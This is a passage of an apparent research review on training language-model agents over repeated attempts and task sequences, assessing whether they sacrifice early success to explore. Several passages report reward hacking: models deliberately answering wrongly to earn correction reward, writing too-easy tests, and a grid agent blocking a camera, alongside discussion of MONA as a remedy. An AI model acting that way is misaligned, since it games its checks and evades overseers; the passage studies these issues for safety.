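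The way they chose models may also explain the low first-attempt success. For this comparison, they saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best third-attempt success. They didn't consider the first attempt, so the reported version may happen to have low first-attempt success. They also trained the single-episode comparison only at 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a 14-billion-parameter model with single-episode training would have done better on the first attempt.

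### MAGE's slow start

Yang and colleagues write that MAGE's performance in the first two episodes "may naturally trail baselines" because its stated objective counts only the last episode. In Sokoban, MAGE's success rises from 40.6% to 77.3%. They call this pattern "slow-start, high-finish" and attribute it to strategic probing. In WebShop, MAGE's success rises from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt.

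But the discounted returns used in training reward a win in the first episode. The measure also exaggerates the improvement because, as in LaMer's results, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once within the given number of attempts. The final figure for household chores covers ten attempts, although training trials had only three.

A rise in the share of tasks solved within a given number of attempts doesn't show that early attempts were probes, because repetition alone would raise it. If a model learned nothing between attempts and had a 40.6% chance of solving any Sokoban board each time, it would solve 65% of boards within two attempts and 79% within three, slightly more than MAGE's final score. In WebShop, a fixed 66.4% chance would give 99.6% within five attempts. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repetition helps less than these figures suggest, and MAGE has a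 real advantage over GiGPO, which finished lower in both environments.

Sokoban is also a poor task for detecting probing, because the model sees the whole board from the start and the prompt states the rules. The model can learn from a failed attempt that pushing a box left was a mistake, but there are no hidden walls to discover. In Jiang and colleagues' results, LaMer gained 13.5 points over its three Sokoban attempts without a weaker start, so a model can get much better at correcting its plans even when there are no hidden facts to find.

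### Unfamiliar chores and harder boards

LaMer's main test of transfer uses ALFWorld. Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of household chore and kept two for testing.

| Chore | Before training | Single-episode training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine under a light | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean and place | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat and place | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
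| Cool and place (new) | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Place two objects (new) | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

LaMer leads by 23 points on cooling and 14 on placing two objects, neither of which was part of training. These new chores are similar to the trained ones, since cooling a potato takes much the same steps as heating one, but with a different appliance. LaMer's lead on cooling is also close to its 22-point lead on cleaning, a trained chore, so it is better on these chores generally and not especially on new ones. The table gives one figure per chore, so it can't show whether training made the model's first attempt worse.

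LaMer still led on harder versions of the training games, but by less. Within three attempts on the original boards, it led by 12 points in Sokoban and 19 in Minesweeper. Its lead was about 10 points with the most boxes tested in Sokoban and about 5 with the most mines tested in Minesweeper.

MAGE also tests transfer on variants of familiar tasks. After training on Sokoban with two boxes, the model solved 91.4% of boards with one box and 46.1% with three. In a changed version of WebShop, it reached 96.1%, compared with 68.8% for GiGPO. Against a stronger tic-tac-toe program than its training opponent, its draw rate rose from 81.2% in first games to 100%. Because it already drew most of its first games, early losses contributed little to this result.

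### Other routes to a weak start and a strong finish

Another possible explanation is that LaMer's models simply vary their play more. Jiang and colleagues had each model attempt the same task many times, grouped identical trajectories and calculated the entropy across the groups, which is zero for a model that always makes the same moves. The untrained model varied most, the single-episode model least, and LaMer was in between.

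More varied play can lower first-attempt success and still raise success within three attempts. A model that plays each Minesweeper board the same way every time, and wins on 52% of boards, gains nothing from two more attempts. A model that varies its moves at random, and has a 44.1% chance of winning on each attempt at any board, solves 69% of boards within two attempts and 83% within three. LaMer reached 66.4% and 74.4%, so random variation on equally difficult boards would more than account for its gain.

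The boards vary in difficulty. LaMer did better with reflections in memory than with the record of play alone, which suggests that the model uses the content of its memory. However, Jiang and colleagues gave the GiGPO model a memory but don't report three attempts by the LaMer model *without* one, which is the control needed to measure the effect of variety.

The training budget could also explain LaMer's weaker first attempts. GiGPO trains on 24 episodes per task, all of them first attempts, while LaMer's eight trials include only eight first attempts. At LaMer's final success rates in Minesweeper, those trials would contain about 15 episodes in total, nearly half of them played after a failure. A model with a third as much practice at first attempts might well be worse at them. This can't be the only influence, because with Llama, LaMer made better first attempts than GiGPO despite having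 less practice at them. Training GiGPO with eight episodes per task, or LaMer with 24 trials, would help to separate the effects.

Training on several attempts may also produce a less specialised opening. *ICPRL* (2026), a study of interactive physics puzzles, found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning alone. It trained one group of models on records in which an expert model often needed five to ten attempts, and another on the same number of first-attempt successes. The models trained only on first-attempt successes started strongly, but those trained on failures and recoveries improved more steeply and finished ahead. This training did not pass any reward from later attempts back to earlier ones, so the pattern can arise without a model learning that early losses can lead to later gains.

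A model could make better use of feedback without doing worse on its first attempt. When a player hits a mine in Minesweeper, the record shows where it was. A model that did its best to win the first game still has this information, and only has to use it in the second. Even deliberate advice about learning across attempts can be cautious. *Meta-TTL* (2026) optimised written instructions for an agent that plays the same text game several times, leaving the model's weights fixed. The resulting instructions repeatedly included strategies such as "verified knowledge retention" and "bounded exploration", which suggest keeping what works and limiting experimentation.

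A model can also do worse on its first attempt because it is rewarded for improving later, even if the worse attempt gathers no information. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to answer a question, argue against their own answer and then give a final one. Their reward is 2.4 when the first answer is right and the model keeps it after a wrong objection. It is also 2.4 when the first answer and the objection are both wrong but the final answer is right. A model rewarded for correcting itself can deliberately give a wrong first answer so that it has something to correct, and Abbasloo and Cheng write that this has happened in their codebase. They therefore checked first answers in the runs they report and found no drop. MAGE needs the same check because it rewards the change in score, and a deliberately bad first game would leave room for improvement without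 revealing anything.

### Why rewarding later success may not be enough

Two other results suggest that a model may not always learn to sacrifice early reward when the objective favours it. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) trained agents that were not language models to maximise total reward over a sequence of episodes. In one example, the first arm of a bandit gives more reward than the average of the other arms, but one of those arms is better still. Finding it means accepting lower rewards at first. Early in training, an agent that explores gets these lower rewards but can't yet use what it finds, so it learns to avoid exploring. It then never gets the practice that would make exploration worthwhile. The paper proposes training one policy to explore and another to exploit.

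*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a different failure in mathematics. The model answered twice, and training passed reward from the second answer back to the first with a discount of 0.8 and added an extra reward to encourage correction. The model still learned not to correct its answers. LaMer avoids this partly because the model tries again only after the environment has reported a failure, so repeating the first attempt is a poor strategy.

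### Changing the rewards in the record

The claim that a model learns from earlier attempts also needs testing, because success can rise for other reasons as past attempts fill the context. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed models their previous attempts with a score for each, then changed the scores. They reversed the scores in one condition, so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best, and randomized or removed them in others.

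The main experiment used Qwen-3.5-9B on two sets of programming problems, with 50 attempts per problem, and on simulated science tasks, with ten attempts per task. The model did better with a record than without one, and the improvement was about the same whether the scores in the record were true, random or left out. With reversed scores, it did slightly worse on the programming problems, but still much better than with no record.

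A second experiment gave six models fixed sets of five attempts. True scores beat random scores, reversed scores and no record in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133, the record helped but true scores did not beat both random and reversed scores, and in the other 213 the record didn't help. This classification probably understates the effect of the scores somewhat, because a problem where true and random scores led to equally good programs counts as one where the score didn't matter.

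The models tended to copy the attempts they were shown. When Qwen saw no earlier attempts, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts raised the share to 34.3%. The share was 30.5% when the attempts came with their true scores, about 27% when all were marked as complete failures, and about 30% when the model was told to try something different. It fell to about 12% when written reflections replaced the raw attempts. This may explain why LaMer did better with reflections alone than with records of play alone, since a model that sees a record of a failed game may repeat it.

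None of the six models had LaMer-style trial-based training. Kwon and colleagues used them as released and explicitly exclude models trained for in-context reinforcement learning. The results therefore don't show that LaMer, ORBIT or MAGE models ignore their feedback, since their training may be what teaches them to use it. The programming tasks also provide little information apart from the score, while the markings in Mastermind narrow down the code even without the word "lost".

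The same method would work well on the trained models. Researchers could give an ORBIT model a record with altered Mastermind markings, or give a LaMer model reflections from a different board. If success on the second attempt fell to the level of a first attempt, the model must have been using the content. If success barely changed, repetition or variety would be the better explanation. This test would measure how the model uses feedback, but not whether it gave anything up to get that feedback.

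### Telling the model how many attempts it has

The simplest way to test whether a model sacrifices success on its first attempt to do better on later ones is to give it the same task, telling it that it has either one attempt or three, and compare first-attempt success. A model that weighs the value of future attempts should do better on the first when it is told it has only one, because it has no later attempts to prepare for. If training only gave the model extra practice, more varied play or better use of feedback, first-attempt success should be the same in both cases.

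A null result would be harder to interpret. LaMer's prompts never state the number of attempts, and ORBIT's always announce several, so neither model was trained to adjust its behavior to that number. Either model might sacrifice its first attempt because it learned to do so in training, even when told that there would be no second. For a model to learn to use the announced number, training would have to vary it.

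Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on math problems, allowing one to five attempts at each and stating the number in the prompt. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer, no matter how many attempts it took. They expected it to answer carefully when it had one attempt and explore more freely when it had more.

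Across five benchmarks, the model trained on multiple attempts solved 45.6% of problems with one attempt, 52.5% with two and 53.8% with four. A model trained on single answers improved only from 42.3% to 43.2% with a second attempt. With one attempt, the multi-attempt model did better than the single-answer model on two benchmarks, worse on two and equally well on one. Its largest relative gain, from 13.3% to 20.0% on the AIME competition, was two problems out of 30.

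Chung and colleagues report the share of problems solved within each number of attempts, but not how often the first answer was right when the model was told it had one, two or five attempts. That comparison would test their expectation directly. Even so, mathematics is a weak test of whether a model sacrifices its first answer to gain information, because the model learns from a wrong answer only that it is wrong. Without a discount for later attempts, it also doesn't matter in which order the model tries its best few answers, so first-answer accuracy could fall when more attempts are available even if the model isn't seeking information.

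*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes a better design from psychology, the Horizon Task, in which a player chooses between two slot machines. The first four choices are dictated, so the player sees either one machine three times and the other once, or each machine twice. The player then has either one free choice or six. A player with only one choice left can't use what it reveals, so if players pick the less familiar machine more often when they have six, they are exploring for information. When both machines are equally familiar, picking the one with the lower average payout more often with six choices than with one indicates random variation. The task can therefore separate purposeful exploration from the varied play that might explain LaMer's results.

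*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) compared GPT-3 with people on this test, *CogBench* (2024) included it in a set of psychological tests for language models, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used it on Centaur, a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments. All three studies came before LaMer, ORBIT and MAGE. Running the test on models trained with those three methods, and on versions trained on single episodes, would take few resources.

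### An action that informs but can't win

Lower success is an indirect sign of sacrifice, and a clearer sign is when a model passes up a move that might win now for one that can't win but helps later. The five-turn version of twenty questions offers this choice on its last turn, when the player can either guess a word or ask another question and certainly lose.

The table shows the chance of winning at least once, assuming that every question splits the remaining words as evenly as possible and that a second game would use the same word.

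| Words left on the last turn | One game: guess | One game: ask | Two games: guess | Two games: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6% | 0% | 27% | 50% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With one game, the player should always guess. With two, it should ask a question when 64 or 32 words remain. When 16 remain, it should guess, because four questions in the second game are enough to identify the word anyway, and the guess might win the first game. A model that has learned to trade early results for later ones should follow this pattern. A model that only varies its moves would sometimes ask and sometimes guess, regardless of the number of games, and one that has learned a fixed habit of asking would ask even when only one game was left.

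ORBIT's existing records may allow a rougher version of this test. If the hidden deck in its simplified Blackjack keeps its order between attempts, drawing extra cards to see them can help on the first attempt but not on the third, which is the last. Researchers could compare how often the model draws on those two attempts when it has the same hand and the same knowledge of the deck. More drawing on the first would be evidence of sacrifice.

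### Measuring what a first attempt reveals

*METTA* (2026), which trains agents that are not language models, plots their paths through mazes over ten episodes. As training progresses, the agent searches a larger area in its first episode and heads more directly for the goal in later ones. Two comparison methods tend to repeat similar paths. The plots are more direct evidence of early exploration than a success rate, although a broader first search doesn't necessarily reduce the chance of reaching the goal. Lin and colleagues counted new states only on second and third attempts. Counting them on first attempts too, and comparing the result with single-episode training, would show whether ORBIT's models begin by searching more widely.

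Researchers can also measure how useful a first attempt is separately from how well a model uses it. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-control tasks, gives every learning strategy the same first attempt at a task, so later differences can't come from a luckier or more informative start. To test whether the LaMer model sacrifices success on its first attempt to gather information, an experiment could instead vary the first attempt and have the same third model always make the second. On every board, this third model would first read a failed attempt by either the LaMer model or the GiGPO model. If it did better with LaMer's failures on the same boards, those failures would contain more useful information. If it did equally well with both, LaMer's advantage would come from how it recovers after a failure.

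All these tests should include games that the model never trained on. For example, a model might learn to ask another question on the last turn of twenty questions without learning anything general about the value of a second attempt. ORBIT's Maze and Mastermind tests show that in-context adaptation can carry over to new rules. No published test of the three methods uses a new game and either varies the announced number of attempts or offers an informative move that rules out an immediate win.

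## Sequences of different tasks

LaMer, ORBIT and MAGE train a model to use early attempts at a task to gather information that helps in later attempts at the same task. In a sequence of different tasks, the model would also have to judge whether information from one task will be useful in the next. For example, the feedback from a lost game of Mastermind is no help once the code changes. No published test of these methods measures this judgment, because each new task starts with an empty context.

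### What training would have to reward

Training rewards a model for giving up one task to help with another only if three conditions hold:

- Something useful carries over between the tasks, such as the context, notes or files.
- What the model does in the earlier task changes how much reward it can earn in the later one.
- The update credits moves in the earlier task with some of that later reward.

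If each task's reward counts only for the moves made in that task, a model can learn to use files from earlier tasks but gets no reward for leaving better files for later ones. A LaMer trial with a discount of zero has the same limitation.

PAPRIKA, ΔBelief-RL and ResidencyRL meet none of these conditions within the model's context, because each task starts afresh and has its own reward. LaMer, ORBIT and MAGE meet all three across attempts at the same task, but none across different tasks. MAGE's poker trials come closest to a sequence of different tasks, because the opponent's hidden type stays the same from game to game even when the cards change.

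The weights also carry over between tasks during training. PAPRIKA's curriculum chooses task groups partly by how much the number of turns varied in earlier games, so how Llama plays affects which tasks it trains on later. But no update rewards a move for its effect on later tasks, so training doesn't encourage Llama to steer its own curriculum.

### Training across task boundaries

*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training that meets all three conditions. The model solves several different tasks in the same environment. After each task, it writes a short hint that becomes part of its instructions for the next one.

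The simplest environment is a version of the game FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The model isn't told which direction each of the four buttons, labelled A to D, moves the player. There are 24 possible assignments, and the correct one stays the same for all four tasks in a sequence. If three of the four neighbouring cells are holes, even a skilled player who doesn't know the assignment has a 75% chance of failing on the first move.

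The return for a move is the average reward of its own task and all the later ones. For moves in the first of four tasks,

return = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄) / 4,

where R₁ to R₄ are the rewards for the four tasks. Moves in the last task get R₄ alone. Training compares each return with those from the same position in other runs of the sequence. A hint gets a small direct reward for correct formatting, so nearly all its credit comes from the tasks that follow.

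Under this rule, giving up early success to learn more requires a much smaller later gain to be worthwhile than under LaMer's discount. Suppose a model could give up a 45% chance of winning the first task to learn more. Averaging makes this worthwhile if it raises success on each of the three later tasks by more than 15 percentage points. If each later task counted 0.6 times as much as the one before, the gain would have to exceed 38 points (45 / (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216)).

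Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these sequences. Success rose from about 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gap between the two tasks grew from 10 percentage points to 31, which is good evidence that the model learned to collect information and pass it on.

This result is weaker evidence that the model sacrifices first-task success to explore. Its first-task success rose during training, and the main results compare it with its own starting point, not with a model trained on separate tasks. If a model trained on separate tasks reached 55% on the first task, exploring could explain why this model reached only 45%. If both reached 45%, there would be no sign that exploring lowered first-task success.

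In this game, a model may also have to sacrifice little in one task to gather information for the next. Pressing a button usually shows which way it leads, even if the player falls into a hole, and a player who knows three buttons can work out the fourth. A model that only tries to win the current task will therefore learn much of what the next one requires.

GridNavigation, one of the environments for a larger model, has a more genuine trade-off. The model crosses a grid whose cells have fixed but unknown costs, then learns the costs of cells near its path. Suppose it knows a route that costs 10 and could try another that costs 8 or 14 with equal probability. The new route costs 11 on average, so trying it is worse for the present task. But if three later tasks need the same crossing, the model can use whichever route costs less each time, at an average cost of 9. The average total is 11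 + 27 = 38, compared with 40 for staying on the known route.

Before training, Qwen3.6-27B did better on its first GridNavigation task than on later ones, so its own hints and the partial cost map were apparently hurting its performance. After training, it earned higher rewards on later tasks. We can't tell from the average reward at each position in the sequence whether it took high-cost routes early to learn about them. A more direct test would offer it the same choice between a known and an unknown route in the first task and in the last, where information about the unknown route has no further use.

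Credit assignment also affected whether the training worked. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues tried ORBIT's approach, which credits every move with the total reward for the whole sequence, and couldn't train effectively on the FrozenLake game. Under that rule, a move in the fourth task gets credit or blame for the results of the first three, which it can't affect.

Some of the benefit transferred to other settings. Training on the FrozenLake game alone improved performance on Alchemy-Random, where the model discovers which elements combine, and on simulated computer-terminal tasks. In the terminal sequences, however, the models did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common. Training must therefore have improved something within each task, but the researchers don't know exactly what. Training on sequences of different tasks also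 helped the models when they attempted one task repeatedly. LaMer, ORBIT and MAGE would need to show transfer in the opposite direction, from repeated attempts at one task to sequences of different tasks.

Froger and colleagues also trained agents on sequences of tasks, in *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences*. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that Froger's team built sequential versions of GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair. The conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carried forward from one task to the next. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable in these long sessions. Reinforcement learning on sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task outside the training set.

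Voss gives no scores by position in the sequence, so it's unclear whether early tasks went worse. Voss also doesn't explain how the training assigned reward across tasks. Practice in long sessions evidently helped, but it could have helped without any later reward reaching earlier actions.

In one robotics example, a change in training improved success on later tasks without reducing it on the first. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, compares training that resets the scene after every task with training that doesn't. Both gave similar success on the first of four tasks. On the second, the robot model OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after training with them, and the gap widened on later tasks. Practice in untidy scenes can help a robot cope with the mess from its last task, even if it did nothing special to prepare for the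 next one.

### What carrying experience over does by itself

Continued sessions also change the behaviour of agents that the researchers have not trained this way. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five commercial agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition the agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier problems, and in the other it started every problem afresh. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout.

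One sequence used the same 150 data columns for five prediction problems, and each problem depended on a different few of them. An agent couldn't resubmit its last solution, but it could reuse a good procedure for finding the columns that mattered.

The main measure is the quality of the agent's best solution so far, averaged over the whole time budget and counted as zero until the agent has a valid solution. If an agent finds its first valid solution three minutes into a 30-minute budget, with a quality of 0.8, and never improves on it, it scores 0.8 × 27/30 = 0.72. If it takes twelve minutes to find an equally good solution, it scores 0.48.

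| Agent | Gain in average quality over time | Gain in final quality |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Keeping the earlier session helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. On average, their best solution so far was 24 points better after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points better at the deadline. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6-Sol, its gain over time varied by up to 7 points, so the three smaller gains in the table are uncertain.

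Much of the benefit came from a faster start. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its session. At a quality of about 0.7, the earlier start accounts for roughly 21 points (0.7 × 9.2/30), which is its entire gain. After the researchers controlled for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent still had an advantage from keeping its session.

They also tested whether the content of the experience mattered. In one sequence, every problem started with a new session, and agents received only written notes from earlier experiments, either in the same sequence or in an unrelated one. Relevant notes improved the first solution for three of the four agents tested but made their later search less efficient, while Sonnet showed the opposite pattern. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant notes improved final quality by similar amounts compared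 with no notes.

*CoReMem* (2026) trains models on successive coding tasks and, during training, compares sessions with and without notes. In each group of eight sessions, four have no memory, three have notes that the frozen original model wrote, and one has notes from a different code repository. A trainer can then distinguish the value of relevant notes from the effect of having any notes at all.

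The research agents could have spent part of an early problem writing reusable tools, though this would have lowered their score on that problem. Qin and colleagues measured gains only from the second problem onwards, so their results don't show whether agents did this. A simple check would be to tell some agents on their first problem that four related problems will follow, tell others that none will, and compare how the two groups spend their half hour.

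An agent's effort can also fall over a session without any training that favours early exploration. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, the average number of steps agents took to answer a user's request fell by 4.3 from the early to the late stages. Agents inspected the data and set up their code at the start, then relied increasingly on what they had built. Judging from the step counts alone, the drop could equally come from a plan to explore first and benefit later, from having less left to do, or from checking less.

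Less checking would be harmful because early mistakes stay in the session. *LongDS-Bench* tested this by resetting the agent's environment once, partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agent was doing badly without one and hurt where it was doing well. Some of this pattern would appear even if the reset had no effect, because the researchers sorted tasks by their no-reset scores on the same requests they used for the comparison. A task that scored low partly by bad luck would tend to score higher on any second run.

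A long session can do more harm than good. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects in which later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. The best agent fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and none finished a whole project. On a subset of subtasks with identical scoring, agents did substantially worse within the full project than in isolation. In work like this, it may be most useful for an agent to take a few more steps to check a figure before later stages depend on it. Like gathering information, this takes effort now for a benefit later, though the agent may learn nothing new about its surroundings.

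### A test for hidden incentives

Training can reward such investments even when its designers intend to score each step separately. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a test for this. The learners were very small, so the work is mainly of historical interest, but the mechanism applies more widely.

At every step, the learner either cooperates or defects. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma between the learner now and the same learner one step later. Defecting always earns more at once, while cooperating raises the next reward by a larger amount. The following payoffs, for example, have this structure:

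| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 1 | 1.5 |
| Defected last time | 0 | 0.5 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting now adds 0.5 to its immediate reward. But a learner that always cooperates earns 1 per step, while one that always defects earns 0.5. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so future reward doesn't count, and a learner that follows the stated objective should defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it has responded to an incentive that the objective was supposed to exclude.

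Population-based training caused some learners to fail. This method trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each copy's updates count only immediate reward, but the replacement step compares rewards collected over many steps. A copy that cooperates throughout that period collects more reward than one that defects, so it is more likely to be copied.

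Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the highest, also failed in some runs. This can happen when the learner repeats an action for long stretches. With the payoffs above, its reward then averages about 1 while cooperating and 0.5 while defecting, so it estimates a higher value for cooperating, even though switching to defection would have raised the reward at any single step.

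The remedy was *context swapping*, which moves the learners between several copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, it improves the next reward in the environment it is leaving, and another learner receives that reward. Cooperation no longer benefits the learner that cooperates, so population-based training stops selecting for it. The learners that had failed the test passed it with context swapping.

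Choosing between saved versions of a language model could have a similar effect. If a developer scores every task separately during training but then keeps the version with the best average over sequences of four tasks, that choice favours a version that happens to leave useful notes or test unfamiliar tools, even though no update rewarded it for doing so. Lin and colleagues chose the ORBIT version with the best third-attempt success, which is a mild example within a trial. A single choice among a few versions exerts much less selection pressure than population-based training, which repeats the selection many times.

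Researchers could adapt this test to language models using the FrozenLake game with unlabelled directions. They would let hints carry over from one task to the next, reward each task separately, and count how often the model presses buttons it doesn't need for the current task. They would then compare training with and without periodic selection on whole sequences. If the extra presses appeared only with selection, selection would be the likely cause.

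### Replacing later reward with an overseer's judgement

In their 2025 paper *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed a more direct way to remove the incentive. They aimed to stop a model from learning multi-step strategies that earn high reward but that its overseers don't want and may not recognise.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward, rₜ, and with the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with a judgement:

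return = rₜ + approvalₜ.

The overseer estimates how useful a step will be for the rest of the task, which makes the evaluation non-myopic. The estimate can't depend on the actual outcome, because that would pass later reward back to the step. The optimisation is myopic, since the model gains nothing from a step's effect on later steps unless the overseer foresaw that effect and approved of it.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and the final reward depended on the program passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy. Training with MONA removed the reason to do this by scoring the tests when the model wrote them and giving them no credit for the program's later success. In a small grid world, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera so that it could keep collecting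 reward, and MONA prevented this too.

The drawback for information gathering is that a question gets credit only for the value the overseer can see in it. In the earlier example of a machine with eight possible faults, asking for the version and then the code always identifies the fault, while two yes-or-no tests identify it half the time.

An overseer who doesn't know that the version explains the code will think that asking for the version wastes a question. With only one yes-or-no test left, the overseer would expect to have to guess among the four remaining faults, with a 25% chance of success. The overseer will therefore prefer to start with a yes-or-no test, and a model trained on this approval will be right half the time when it could always have been right. Ordinary training on outcomes could teach the model the better strategy, provided that it sometimes asks for the version and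 then for the code.

The overseer doesn't need to be sure of the connection. If it gives a probability q that the version explains the code, the value of asking for the version is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.25,

which exceeds 0.5 when q is above one third. So the method loses valuable questions mainly when the overseer has no idea why they might matter. This is most likely in research and unfamiliar software, where finding out which facts matter is much of the work.

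An overseer that is given the hidden facts could recognise a question that leads towards the answer, but it might undervalue searching for something it already knows, as SWE-Ladder's teacher may have done when it saw the whole repair. A good overseer has to estimate how useful the question is to a model that lacks those facts. DialogGRPO avoids this difficulty by scoring a question on sampled continuations of the conversation, but this credits the question with later results, which MONA is designed to prevent.

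The size of this drawback also depends on where the trainers cut off credit. If they treat each turn as a separate step, the reward for every question depends on the overseer's foresight. If they treat a whole task as one step, ordinary outcome rewards can still teach the model to ask for the machine's version, because the benefit comes within the same task. Only actions meant to help with other tasks would need approval. In *Connect the Dots*, trainers would have to judge each hint when the model writes it. That would be easy for the FrozenLake game, where they can check the button assignments, but much harder for hints about which research methods to try next, since even relevant notes did not reliably help the agents in Qin and colleagues' study.

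MONA can still train a model to accept a worse result now for a better one later, but only in the kinds of situation where the overseer has approved of doing so. In GridNavigation, for example, the overseer can approve a route with a worse immediate result if it judges that the route will reveal enough to make up for it. Training will then make the model more likely to take that route.
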